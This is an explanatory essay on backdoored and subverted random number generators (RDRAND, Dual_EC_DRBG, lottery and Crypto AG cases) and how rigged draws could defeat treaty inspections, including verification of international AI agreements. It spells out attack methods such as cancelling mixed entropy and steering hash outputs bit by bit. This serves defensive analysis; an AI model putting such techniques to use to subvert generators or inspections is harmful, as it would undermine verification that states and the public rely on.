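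The good source doesn't have to be perfect. The XOR of two independent strings is never easier to guess than either string alone, and XORing two independent biased bits reduces the bias. In the raw noise from a typical Ivy Bridge chip, one of the two bit values came up about 56% of the time. The XOR of two such independent bits is 0 with probability 0.56² + 0.44², or 50.7%, which is close to a fair coin.

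Mixing can fail to protect against a bad source if Y can depend on X. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and the second source reads X before producing Y. If it returns Y = X, Z is always 0, and if it returns the opposite of X, Z is always 1. In both cases, Y is a fair coin toss when tested by itself.

With longer strings, a saboteur can choose any target t and have the second source return Y = X XOR t. The two copies of X cancel, so Z equals t. If t comes from a good cipher under a secret key, X, Y and Z all pass every practical test. To rule this out, a buyer has to know what the second source could read before it produced Y.

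### Hornby's demonstration

Linux once combined its sources in this unsafe order. It hashed its entropy pool, XORed RDRAND's output into the hash, and gave the result to the program that had asked for random numbers. The hash was already in memory when the processor ran RDRAND.

Hornby's *Prototyping an RDRAND Backdoor in Bochs* (2014) showed how a malicious processor could control Linux's random output despite the mixing. Unable to make such a processor, Hornby altered Bochs, a program that simulates one. The altered RDRAND instruction found the hash of Linux's mixed sources in the simulated memory and returned a value that cancelled it, leaving text that Hornby had chosen. When a user asked for random bytes, Linux printed the same short phrase repeatedly. The attack worked on 32-bit versions of four Linux distributions. To avoid notice, a real saboteur would use encrypted output instead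 of a phrase.

The altered instruction misbehaved only when the operating system's core called it. Other programs got ordinary-looking numbers, so testing RDRAND directly would have found nothing wrong.

Hornby took no position on whether Intel's processors contain a backdoor. This attack requires much more than a generator with a secret key, because the processor has to detect what Linux is doing and read the right part of memory. In *random*, a note on one of his repairs to Linux, Ts'o mocked the idea that the NSA could add such "a massive hack" without hundreds of Intel engineers knowing. His argument is reasonable for a processor sold by the million, but weaker for a small batch of special equipment that one government builds for a treaty.

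### How Linux changed its mixing

Ts'o was sceptical of the threat, but the repair took little effort. In *random* (September 2013), he had already proposed adding RDRAND's output at an earlier step, so that the hash function SHA-1 would process it before any program saw the result. He included the change in */dev/random changes for 3.13* (2013), for the version after the one Hornby attacked. The later repair used RDRAND's output to set the hash's starting value.

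This still left the processor with an unusual amount of influence. Donenfeld (2021), in *random*, objected that SHA-1's specification did not provide for this use and that a malicious processor might choose harmful starting values. He replaced SHA-1 with BLAKE2s, a newer hash function.

A flaw like the one Hornby exploited also existed elsewhere. Each time Linux reseeded its deterministic generator, about every five minutes, it XORed the processor's numbers into the generator's state. A processor with access to that state could therefore have set it to any value. Donenfeld (2022), in *random*, removed this step and sent the processor's numbers through the hash instead.

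According to Donenfeld (2022), in *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18*, Linux now hashes its other sources into a key τ, and then calculates the new seed from τ and the processor's number R:

seed = BLAKE2s(τ, R, 1)

To force a particular seed, the processor would have to find an R that hashes to it, and nobody knows how to do that. Donenfeld concluded that the processor's contribution now either helps or does nothing, "but never hurts".

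### Steering a hash by trial and error

Bernstein held much the same view in September 2013, when he wrote that adding RDRAND to a system that hashes its sources together does no harm. Five months later, on the cr.yp.to blog (2014), he argued that an added source can do harm if it can read the others.

Suppose a system computes its seed as H(x, y, z), where H is a hash function, x and y come from honest sources, and z comes from a malicious chip that can read x and y. The chip picks a random r and computes H(x, y, r). If the result starts with four zero bits, the chip returns r as z. Otherwise it tries another r. One hash in 16 starts with four zero bits, so the chip needs about 16 tries.

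Each further bit the chip controls doubles the work, so it can't choose a whole 256-bit seed. The number of tries it can make is limited by the time between reading the other sources and giving its output. If it can compute ten million hashes a second and delay its output by a millisecond, it can make 10,000 tries and control about 13 bits.

Further processing doesn't prevent this, because the chip can apply the same processing in each trial. The chip can also hide the pattern by aiming for the next four bits of a secret encrypted sequence instead of 0000. So Donenfeld's change prevents the processor from choosing the whole seed, but a processor that can read τ could still steer a few bits after each reseeding.

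Four bits are enough to break some systems. Anyone who can predict the first four bits of the secret random number behind each DSA signature can work out the signing key after a fairly small number of signatures. Controlling four bits of an elliptic-curve key does less direct damage, because it speeds up the best attack only fourfold. But a malicious chip could also choose one bit of each new public key, which takes about two tries, and use those bits over a series of keys to leak an encrypted copy of the user's long-term secret key.

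An inspection draw is easier to steer than a cryptographic key, because any list that misses the hidden sites will do for a cheating host. In the earlier example of a host with something hidden at 30 of 100 sites, about one list in 44 misses them all. A chip that can read the other inputs would therefore need to try about 44 values for its own input to get such a list.

Bernstein suggests reading the most suspect source first, before the others have produced anything. Kelsey (2014), in *Entropy Attacks!*, applied this to Intel's generator, suggesting that a system could take 256 bits from RDRAND and only then collect entropy from elsewhere. Kelsey added that this was probably "pointless paranoia", because little can protect a computer with a malicious processor. The advice is more useful when the suspect source is a separate device that cannot read the computer's memory later.

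Another of Bernstein's remedies is to make the hash slow. If each calculation takes a tenth of a second, 44 tries take more than four seconds, which somebody might notice. He also recommends collecting entropy once and computing everything afterwards from a single 256-bit key, so that a malicious source gets only one chance.

People usually add fresh entropy so that a generator can recover after someone steals its state. Bernstein replies that the thief has probably also obtained the long-term keys generated from that state. Brown, in *Discussion*, a mailing-list message from March 2014, drew the more general lesson that protecting against one unusual threat can weaken protection against another. An inspectorate has less reason to seed only once, since it may have no long-term keys to lose and Calandrino and colleagues advise a fresh seed for each draw. But it would then have to read its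 sources in the right order every time.

### Post-processing a backdoored generator

A buyer with only one generator might try to make it safe by hashing its output. This would defeat the known attack on Dual_EC_DRBG, because the attacker needs most of an x-coordinate. Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (2015), asked whether hashing would also work against a designer who expected it.

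They define a backdoored generator by three algorithms. The first creates a public key, which is part of the published design, and a matching secret key. The second is the generator itself, and the third is the attack, which uses the secret key. To anyone without that key, the output must be indistinguishable from random bits. Their strongest attack recovers the generator's state or calculates one output from another.

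Dodis and colleagues proved that backdoored generators exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look like random bits. To build a backdoored generator from such encryption, a designer can make each output an encrypted message that reveals the next state to the holder of the secret key. Dual_EC_DRBG works in essentially this way. Conversely, anyone with a backdoored generator can use it to send secret bits. The sender transmits some of the generator's output for a 1 and random bits for a 0, and only the holder of the secret key can tell the two apart.

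Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from ordinary ciphers and hash functions alone, so a published generator that uses only those is less likely to contain a backdoor of this kind. This gives little assurance to the buyer of a sealed device, because the device could hide an ordinary secret key.

Dodis and colleagues call post-processing that removes a backdoor an immunizer. Whether it works depends on what the generator's designer knows about it:

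| What the designer and attacker know | Result |
|---|---|
| The designer knows the exact post-processing in advance | No fixed method works against every backdoored generator |
| The post-processing uses a random value chosen after the design is final, which the attacker then learns | Hashing the output together with that value works, but a reversible cipher can fail |
| Neither ever learns the random value | A keyed function with random-looking output works, including a good cipher |

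The failure in the top row comes from the same trial and error that Bernstein described. The generator encrypts its own state under the designer's public key. It then generates candidate outputs and hashes each until the hash starts with the next bit of the encrypted state, which takes about two tries. If the encrypted state is 512 bits long, the attacker collects 512 hashed outputs, reads one bit from each, decrypts the state and predicts the outputs that follow.

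A salt, which is a random value chosen later, prevents this because the generator can no longer calculate what the user will see. If the salt has 128 bits and the generator can make 2^40 guesses, its chance of guessing the salt is 2^−88. The attacker knows the salt, but still has to guess the generator's raw output to learn anything from the hash. Dodis and colleagues show that this is hard even with the secret key. If the attacker could often guess a raw output in advance, separate runs of the generator would often give the same output, and outsiders would notice the repeats. The proof treats the hash as an ideal random function. Replacing the hash with a reversible cipher is not enough, because an attacker who learns the cipher's key can decrypt the output and use the backdoor as before.

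A treaty monitor could use this result by rolling dice to choose the salt after the supplier hands over the finished generator. The dice would have to supply enough entropy, and the supplier must be unable to change the generator afterwards.

*Cliptography* instead formalizes the rule that designers should derive constants openly. This approach yields a generator without a backdoor and doesn't need the honest random value that Dodis and colleagues rely on. But a buyer often can't change the constants inside a sealed device.

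### Using two generators

If no trustworthy salt is available, a second generator can take its place. Ball, Dodis and Goldin proved in *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* (2023) that hashing together the outputs of two separately seeded generators removes any backdoor, even if the designer knows the hash function in advance. The generators can even be two copies of the same backdoored design. This proof also treats the hash as an ideal random function, and the paper showed that a proof from standard assumptions is probably impossible for ordinary hash functions.

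XOR is a less reliable way to combine the outputs of backdoored generators. A generator can be backdoored so that all its outputs are encryptions of zero. If a known assumption about error-correcting codes holds, someone with the secret key can then distinguish the XOR of two such outputs from random bits more often than chance. This attack does not predict the combined output, but it is enough to break the usual definition of security.

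This is consistent with the earlier proof about XOR, which assumes that one input is uniform from the attacker's point of view. The output of a backdoored generator looks uniform only to people without the key.

Ball and colleagues also considered two generators from independent designers, such as the United States and China, who later pool their secrets. The hash still works in this case. Ball and colleagues suspect that XOR doesn't, but the question is open. Rival states that combine their generators should therefore hash the outputs together rather than XOR them.

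### Fresh entropy and old outputs

Regularly adding fresh entropy doesn't necessarily defeat a backdoor, even though the backdoor's owner can't predict that entropy. *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) showed that a generator can take in fresh entropy correctly, meet the strictest usual definition of security and still have a backdoor.

The backdoored generator saves an encrypted copy of its state after each refresh and keeps the latest k copies. About half the time it gives ordinary output, and otherwise it outputs the encrypted copies, scrambled so that they look new. Someone who has the secret key and sees one output has about a one-in-four chance of calculating a chosen earlier output, from up to k refreshes ago. This works only if the output they see contains the encrypted copies and the earlier output was an ordinary one, and each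 of these is true about half the time.

Storing those copies takes memory, and Degabriele and colleagues prove that this limits the backdoor. If the generator's state is small, nobody can recover all its earlier states across many refreshes, whatever secrets they hold. The proof doesn't rule out a backdoor that reveals one old state, some of the old outputs, or outputs that come after a refresh.

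A backdoor that reveals only a generator's earlier outputs is harmless once the inspectors have visited every site on the list. But if they draw a year's visits in January and use the same generator for other purposes in March, an output from March could reveal the visits still to come.

### Certified quantum randomness as an immunizer

*Applications of Certified Randomness* (Amer, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a quantum computer as an immunizer. In the protocols it discusses, an ordinary computer sends random challenges to the quantum computer and checks the replies. Under certain assumptions about what computers can do in the time allowed, replies that pass must contain new randomness, even if nobody trusts the quantum computer.

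In this proposal, the suspect generator supplies the challenges for the quantum computer. The computer lacks the backdoor's secret, so it can't distinguish the challenges from random ones, and the guarantee still holds. The final output is independent of the challenges, so someone who can predict every challenge still can't predict the output.

This works only if the quantum computer doesn't have the secret and can't communicate with the outside world. A state that supplied both machines could break the first condition. Amer and colleagues sketch the idea and leave a full security analysis to later work. Their argument also covers only challenges that the quantum computer can't distinguish from uniform ones, which excludes those from a weak source with detectable bias. *Certified randomness amplification* (November 2025) addresses that gap by reporting an experiment that used a remote quantum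 computer to turn imperfect randomness into nearly perfect randomness.

### Conditions for a safe mixture

Mixing sources protects an inspection draw if all of these conditions hold:

- **At least one source is honest and has enough entropy.** Two generators with Debian's fault can produce only about 1.07 billion combinations, which a machine that tries a billion a second could search in about a second.
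- **That source is independent of the others.** Two identical devices that start in the same state produce the same numbers, and their XOR is always zero.
- **Every contribution is fixed before anyone who supplies another can see it.** A system can read the suspect source first, or the parties can publish commitments to their numbers before revealing them.
- **No supplier controls the combining step.** A dishonest computer can accept everyone's numbers, ignore them and print a list that its supplier chose.

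The last condition is hard to check for secret keys, because their owner can't publish the inputs. But after an inspection round, the parties can reveal every contribution and recalculate the list on their own computers.

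## What could a treaty party gain by supplying the code or chips that select inspections?

Mixing several generators takes work, and some treaty parties may have none to contribute, so an inspectorate might accept a single finished device or program from whoever offers it. The supplier could be a host, a monitor (a party that inspects the hosts), or an outsider such as a company or a neutral state, and each would want something different from a subverted generator.

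### Hosts, monitors and outsiders

A host that builds the device for selecting inspections could learn early which sites will be inspected. It can keep a copy of the device's secret key and calculate every list of sites itself. The device doesn't have to send anything, so locking it in a safe and keeping it off the internet doesn't prevent this. The host can then clear the listed sites before the inspectors arrive, and they find nothing. They would also find nothing if the host were complying, so they can't tell from a clean record whether it is cheating. Their best clue might be satellite pictures of unusual activity at the listed sites before the host should have known the list.

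A monitor that supplies the selection device could get sites of its choice onto the inspection list. Random selection protects hosts as well as monitors, because it limits how often inspectors can visit a laboratory or base that interests their own intelligence service for other reasons. If inspectors visit 50 of 1,000 sites each quarter, a fair draw gives any particular site a 5% chance of selection. But the monitor can build the device to try seeds until one produces a list with the sites it wants. This takes about 20 tries on average for one chosen site, about 408 for two, and about 8,500 for three. The list is still a genuine output of the agreed program, so anyone who recalculates it from the published seed will get the same result.

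The host could check for rigging by privately listing its 20 most sensitive sites and counting how many are selected. An honest draw should pick about one of them each quarter, with only about one chance in 450 of picking five or more. But a cautious monitor might steer just one visit each quarter to a sensitive site. That would raise the yearly total from about four to about eight. An honest generator produces eight or more in about one year in 20, so the host would have reason for suspicion but no proof.

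An outside supplier could do either of these things for its own purposes, or sell the knowledge. It could prove to a buyer that the knowledge is real by showing them the next inspection list before the inspectors draw it. Rival parties may prefer an outside supplier because it has no stake in the treaty, but each has a reason to bribe it or secretly buy it.

When two treaty states inspect each other, each is both host and monitor. If one of them supplies the equipment that selects inspections for both sides, it can predict the visits to its own sites and choose which of its rival's sites to visit.

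### A treaty with 1,000 sites

Suppose a host has 1,000 declared sites and is breaking the rules at ten of them. Inspectors visit 50 sites each quarter and always recognise a violation when they see one. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, an honest draw catches at least one violation with probability

1 − C(990, 50) / C(1000, 50) = 40.3%

The host has a 12.7% chance (0.597^4) of escaping all four quarterly draws in a year, so the inspectors have an 87.3% chance of catching it. If the host knows every list in advance and can move its violations, the inspectors' chance falls to zero.

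A host with less complete knowledge can still gain a lot. For instance, it might have supplied one of two devices that each choose 25 sites. It can then avoid half of every list:

| What the host knows before each draw | Caught in one quarter | Caught within four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 87.3% |
| All 32,768 lists that a 15-bit seed can produce, with a new seed each quarter | about 38% | about 85% |
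| Half of each list | 23.0% | 64.8% |
| Nothing before the first draw, everything afterwards | 40.3% in the first, then 0 | 40.3% |
| Every list | 0 | 0 |

A 15-bit seed gives the host little advantage before a draw if the inspectorate picks a new seed each time. The host can generate all 32,768 lists and use the ten sites that appear on the fewest, but every site appears on roughly 5% of the lists, so the host gains only about two percentage points.

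The short seed helps the host much more once inspections begin. If the inspectors visit sites in the order drawn, the host can narrow the possible lists to about 33 after the first visit and usually to the right one after the second. (If they visit in some other order, this takes four or five visits.) A host that can clear a site within days is then at risk only during the first two visits, and its chance of being caught falls from 40.3% to about 2%.

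The host gains even more if the inspectorate seeds the generator once and draws every list from the same stream. There are about 2^282 ways to choose 50 sites from 1,000 but only 32,768 (2^15) seeds, so one published list is almost certainly enough to identify the seed. The host tries every seed on its own copy of the program, finds the one that gives the published list, and runs the program forwards to get the later lists. The fourth row of the table shows this case, in which the inspectorate can catch the host only with the first draw.

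A host's rivals could exploit a short seed too, so it may prefer a backdoor that needs a secret key.

### When would a Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor work?

Even someone who knows d, the secret number behind Dual_EC_DRBG, needs to see enough raw output to recover the generator's state, and ordinary inspection lists don't show enough.

Suppose the inspectorate splits the output into 32-bit numbers, divides each by 1,000, and uses the remainder as the site number. Each site number then reveals only about 10 of the 32 bits. One 240-bit block of output contains seven complete 32-bit numbers, so even an attacker who knows the order of the sites learns only about 70 of the block's bits. The attacker still lacks the other 170, along with the 16 that the generator always discards. About 2^185 possible points remain, far more than the roughly 2^128 steps needed to break the curve without d, so the backdoor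 is useless to an attacker who sees only the lists.

The inspectorate might also publish the raw blocks so that everyone can check its arithmetic. The attacker would then have to try only about 2^15 candidates, which takes seconds, and could test each against the site numbers that came from the following block. If the next quarter's list came from the same stream, the attacker could calculate it. A fresh seed each quarter would make the old block useless for this.

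A delegation that knew d could therefore propose publishing the raw output and appear to want only transparency. Extended Random could look just as harmless, since longer nonces do no harm when the generator is sound. The inspectorate could also leak raw output by accident. If the computer that draws the list also makes encrypted connections, it may send whole blocks of that output in its nonces, as Juniper's firewalls did.

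A supplier that builds the whole device doesn't need such leaks. It can make the device encrypt a counter under a secret key, then work out the counter's position from one ordinary list.

### The lottery that was predictable on three dates

The closest proven precedent is a fraud in American lotteries. Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association in Iowa, was responsible for building and programming computers that drew winning numbers, according to Sophos (2016). He secretly altered some of the computers, and his associates bought winning tickets.

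Most of the computers had been wiped or destroyed by the time investigators suspected him. The breakthrough, according to NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal*, was that Wisconsin still had a generator used for a $2 million jackpot. Somebody had added unauthorised code to it after a security firm checked it and found it legitimate.

The added code took over only if a draw took place after 8 p.m. on 27 May, 23 November or 29 December, and that date fell on a Wednesday or Saturday. The computer then used an algorithm whose results Tipton could predict. A game drawn every Wednesday and Saturday has about 104 draws a year, and on average fewer than one of them would meet these conditions. A tester who ran the machine on any other day would have seen only the normal generator.

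The evidence against Tipton is unusually strong. iNFOnews' *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say* reports that all six prizes linked to him came from draws on 23 November or 29 December between 2005 and 2011. Investigators also recreated draws and got the same winning numbers. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a 25-year sentence. He later sued Iowa, saying he had confessed under pressure, but a coerced confession would not explain the recovered code.

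Iowa's highest court ruled that the state had charged him too late over the largest jackpot, $16.5 million in 2010, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. The ruling did not affect the other cases.

According to Softpedia, the altered program file matched the original except for two blocks of code. An exact comparison with the certified file after the security check would therefore have exposed the change immediately. The draw computer in Iowa had no network connection and was kept in a locked, glass-walled room, which only two people could enter at a time, under camera surveillance. These precautions failed because the person who could predict the numbers helped maintain the machines.

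The case also shows how far a single supplier's problem can spread. CBS News' *Jackpot-fixing investigation expands to more state lotteries* reports that investigators began examining payouts in 37 other states and territories that had used the association's generators. One trusted employee could cause this without the association itself being dishonest.

Lottery fraud is easier to discover than inspection fraud, because a lottery cheat has to claim a prize, whereas a host that avoids an inspection has nothing to collect. Tipton's scheme began to unravel when lawyers tried to collect the 2010 jackpot for an anonymous ticket owner and the Iowa Lottery refused to pay.

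People who check a generator may learn how to cheat it. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris worked for Nevada's gambling regulator, finding flaws in casino game software. He used his access to the source code to alter some slot machines so that they paid out after a particular sequence of coins. He also wrote a program to predict the numbers in keno, a lottery-like game. He was caught after an accomplice tried to collect a large keno win. A treaty inspectorate that asks experts to review its code faces the same risk if the generator is weak, because a reviewer who finds the flaw can keep it secret.

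### Rigged machines from a neutral country

Governments have bought subverted equipment from an outside supplier. Crypto AG, based in neutral Switzerland, was one of the world's leading makers of encryption machines, and more than 120 countries bought its equipment. According to DW, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, jointly ran the company and from 1970 rigged its machines so that they could read messages sent on them.

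The relationship with American intelligence began earlier. The National Security Archive (2020) published papers of the American codebreaker William Friedman that document his dealings with the company's founder, Boris Hagelin. It also describes press reports that the two men met in 1951 and reached an informal understanding about control of the company's machines. DW's account rests on a joint investigation by German and Swiss broadcasters and the *Washington Post*, published in February 2020, half a century after the rigging it describes began.

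These machines encrypted messages rather than choosing inspection sites, but their customers were in a position similar to an inspectorate's. They could tell that a machine worked without knowing who understood its weakness. The supplier's nationality gave them a reason to trust it, but its real owners were two members of a military alliance.

Wccftech, retelling the press reports, says that the company made at least two versions of its products, secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. The same tactic would deceive a treaty party that had its own device examined and assumed the others were the same. Wccftech also says that other European intelligence services had learned of the arrangement or worked it out, and that some wanted a similar deal. A backdoor in treaty equipment could attract partners in the same way, and each new partner would be able to predict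 the inspections.

### Random choices in an AI agreement

No treaty yet exists that limits AI development and includes inspections, but researchers have described how one could work. Much of the checking would rely on random samples, because inspectors can't examine everything that thousands of chips do over several months.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest many uses for such samples. One is to re-run random parts of a declared workload, such as the training of an AI model, to see whether they give the results that the host reported. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also propose partial re-running, in a data centre that all parties trust. Other samples would cover network traffic, the location of chips and the monitoring equipment itself. In each case, somebody could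 profit from knowing the choice beforehand:

| What the sample covers | Who gains from predicting it | How that party could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a workload to re-run | The host | Make only those parts genuine |
| Network traffic to record | The host | Send undeclared traffic when nothing is recording |
| AI chips whose location and owner the monitor checks | The host | Divert only chips outside the sample |
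| Sealed cases to inspect for tampering | The host | Open only the other cases |
| Monitoring devices to take apart | The monitor, if it supplied them | Hide spying equipment only in the other devices |

The bottom row reverses the usual roles. Here the host needs a fair draw, because it has to check that the monitor's devices don't steal its secrets.

Predicting the draw can be worth even more to a host when the monitor is checking a training run than when it is inspecting physical sites. Suppose a training run has 10,000 parts and the monitor re-runs 100 of them. If the host has falsified 100 parts, an honest draw has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. A host that knows the draw can falsify the other 9,900 and use the computing time for something else. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might also be able to fake results that pass a re-run, so the monitor would need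 further tests even if its draw were honest.

Karamuk and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the owner of private data chooses the sample. They argue that outsiders can learn little about the quality of a secret AI test from questions its owner selected. The same applies to audits of training data and rule compliance. An owner that can predict a supposedly random sample is in almost the same position, except that outsiders believe the sample is fair.

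The number of sites could also be large. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many data centres that are far apart, so a treaty would have to cover small centres too. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion. The longer the list of sites, the smaller the share that inspectors can visit, and the more the result depends on how they choose which sites to visit.

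### Random numbers in chip licences

An agreement might also use random numbers inside AI chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. A circuit lets its part of the chip work only while it has a valid licence, so a chip whose owner breaks the agreement soon stops. Renewing a licence has three steps:

1. The circuit generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number, and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
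2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The circuit checks the signature and allows a fixed amount of further use.

The nonce stops the owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie estimates that a million chips would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of the old ones is about 10^−25.

With a subverted generator, an owner could instead collect enough licences to keep many circuits working without asking the authority. Suppose the nonces looked like 128-bit numbers but had only 32 bits of entropy, and that a licence worked in any circuit with the same nonce, as Petrie's estimate assumes. An owner with 1,000 chips, each with 1,000 circuits that renew twice a day, would collect two million licences a day. After five years, these would cover about 57% of the nonces the generator could produce.

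Petrie acknowledges that the integrity of a random number generator "can be difficult to verify" and suggests that some circuits should instead make the nonce by combining their serial number with a counter that only goes up. This works because a licence requires only that the nonce never repeats. The owner can be allowed to predict it if the authority limits how many licences it issues. An inspectorate can't replace its draw with a counter, because its list has to be unpredictable.

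Another of Petrie's designs does need unpredictable nonces. The circuit and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 of them for the authority to reveal. After 100 licences, an attacker may have seen half of the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. With a one-second delay after each attempt, this takes about a year. But if the chip's maker had rigged the generator to select only bits it had selected before, the attacker would not have to guess any.

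### Who would make the chips?

Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the obstacles to using a host's own AI chips for verification, especially between the United States and China. The monitor and the host may both distrust the companies that designed and made the chips. Petrie warns that a state trying to defeat the system might have helped design or manufacture the chip. The paper recommends auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips, but that sample must also be chosen by a draw that nobody has rigged.

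Separate monitoring devices would avoid some of these problems, because the parties could keep the devices simple and examine them together. Harack and colleagues recommend purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. They think states could verify rules about computing in data centres after a few years of serious effort.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the devices a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the furthest from ready. The parties therefore have a chance to agree where the random numbers will come from before anyone builds equipment that depends on one supplier.

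Ansari argues that such devices don't have to resist every attack by a state, as long as they reveal tampering. This is a reasonable standard for changes made after delivery, like those in the lottery computers. It doesn't help against a supplier that put a secret key in the original design, because the supplier can use the key without opening the case.

### China's questions about the H20

Suspicion of this kind has already affected the trade in AI chips. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chips it sold in China and to provide supporting documents (Fortune, 2025).

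The regulator's reasons, quoted by TRT World, were that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips and that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* explains that the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that May, would require location tracking in AI chips under export restrictions. But a proposal to add tracking is not evidence that the H20 already had it.

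Nvidia denied the claim the same day. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, a spokesperson said the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. The article adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. In August, Nvidia repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and said its chips should not have such features.

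The suspicions about Nvidia's H20 chip are unproven. They concerned tracking and remote shutdown, and neither side mentioned random numbers. The case is relevant because a government had to decide whether to rely on a complex chip from a rival country's company, as a treaty party would. Nvidia could supply documents describing the design, but the regulator would still have to establish that the chips matched it.

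Both sides also had other interests. The United States had banned sales of the H20 to China in April and then reversed the ban, and Quartz quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology. China had commercial reasons to discourage its companies from buying the chip, as Nvidia did to reassure them. A treaty party that questions a rival's generator may face similar doubts about its motives, even if its concern is genuine.

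The dispute also points to a political problem for AI agreements. Researchers want to use features such as location tracking and remote shutdown for verification. A state might accept these features if it had agreed to them and shared control of them, but they would look like a backdoor if a foreign supplier controlled them alone.

### Wouldn't a state find an easier way to cheat?

Building a secret data centre and never declaring it may be a simpler way to break a treaty than subverting a generator. Even a perfectly random draw from the declared sites would never select it. Scher and Thiergart think secret centres may be hard to detect, and recommend tracking the chips instead of relying on finding the buildings.

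A host might also attack the chips directly. Baker and colleagues describe the security record of such hardware as mixed at best, and cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in certain security features of Intel and AMD products. If a host can falsify what its chips report, it may not care which ones the monitor selects.

This is a strong objection for the early years of a treaty. A cheat will generally choose the least risky route, and few states could get a subverted generator accepted. The United States might lose more than it gained if others found its backdoor in the inspectorate's equipment, since they would then doubt every other device it had supplied.

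A host's choice between breaking the rules at declared sites and building a secret data centre may change as the other checks improve. In the example with 1,000 sites, a host that breaks the rules at ten declared sites has an 87.3% chance of being caught within a year. If it thinks inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, it will prefer the secret centre. If chip tracking and intelligence raise that chance to 90%, the declared sites become slightly safer for the host, and a host that can predict the inspections has even more reason to break the rules there.

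A secret data centre also needs buildings, electricity, diverted chips and many staff, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes and interviews, which rely on the difficulty of colluding in a large group without leaks. A host that has supplied the generator needs only a few people to know the key. It still has to hide the violation from staff at its own sites, but it can use a data centre that has a legitimate reason to exist.

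The value of predicting an inspection also depends on how quickly the host can hide what it is doing. A host that knows about a visit three months ahead can't move a large data centre, but it can stop a forbidden workload and start a permitted one much faster than it could empty a missile base. If the inspectors also examine old records, the host has to falsify those too, which is easier if it knows which records they will choose.

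The objection is much weaker when applied to a monitor. Unless the treaty allows inspections on demand, a state that wants its experts inside a particular foreign laboratory has few legal ways to get them there unless the random draw happens to select that laboratory.

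## How can rival parties select inspections without trusting each other's equipment?

Hosts and monitors can both gain from rigging a draw, so neither has much reason to accept equipment that only the other side has examined. Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on this problem for decades because it also affects the instruments that measure warheads. One of their solutions itself requires a random choice, but there are several ways to draw lots fairly without a generator that everyone trusts.

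### Certification and authentication

Before a host lets an instrument near a warhead, it checks that the instrument is safe and cannot leak the weapon's design, which specialists call certification. The monitor has to check that the instrument correctly reports what it measures, which they call authentication. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains why it is hard to do both. Each party wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private, because whoever does so can alter it after the other has approved it.

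The New START treaty between the United States and Russia gave the host much of this advantage. According to Vavrek and colleagues, a monitor that supplied its own equipment had to send it to the host's country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it, with an inspector present, and kept it in its own facility between uses. The monitor authenticated the equipment mainly by checking that the detectors responded to a radioactive test source. The equipment only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that certain delivery systems carried no nuclear material. A treaty that involved measuring the warheads themselves would need stricter checks.

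MacArthur and his co-authors, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose letting the monitor choose among identical copies:

1. The two parties design the instrument together, and neither may include a component that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random to use and one or more to take home. The parties store the rest under joint seal.
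4. The monitor takes its copies apart at home, with as much time and equipment as it likes.
5. The parties test the chosen copy together in the host's facility and then use it.

The host is the last party to privately inspect the copy of the equipment that measures the warhead, and the monitor never takes home a copy that has been near a warhead.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the monitor uses one and dismantles three. Assume that its examination always detects tampering. If the host has tampered with t copies, the chance that the monitor uses one of them and finds nothing wrong with the other three is

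t/10 × C(10 − t, 3) / C(9, 3)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Copies the host tampers with | Monitor uses a tampered copy and finds none | Monitor finds a tampered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% |

The host does best by tampering with two copies, but it is then four times as likely to be exposed as to succeed. Dismantling more of the ten copies cannot push the host's chance below 10%, because a host that alters a single copy always has one chance in ten that the monitor will use it. Making more copies helps little unless the monitor also dismantles more. With 100 copies and three dismantled, the host's best chance is still nearly 11%, but it falls to about 1.5% if the monitor dismantles 30.

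That many warhead detectors would be expensive. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues suggest building the instrument from small modules and choosing among those, though very small modules would be easy to lose track of.

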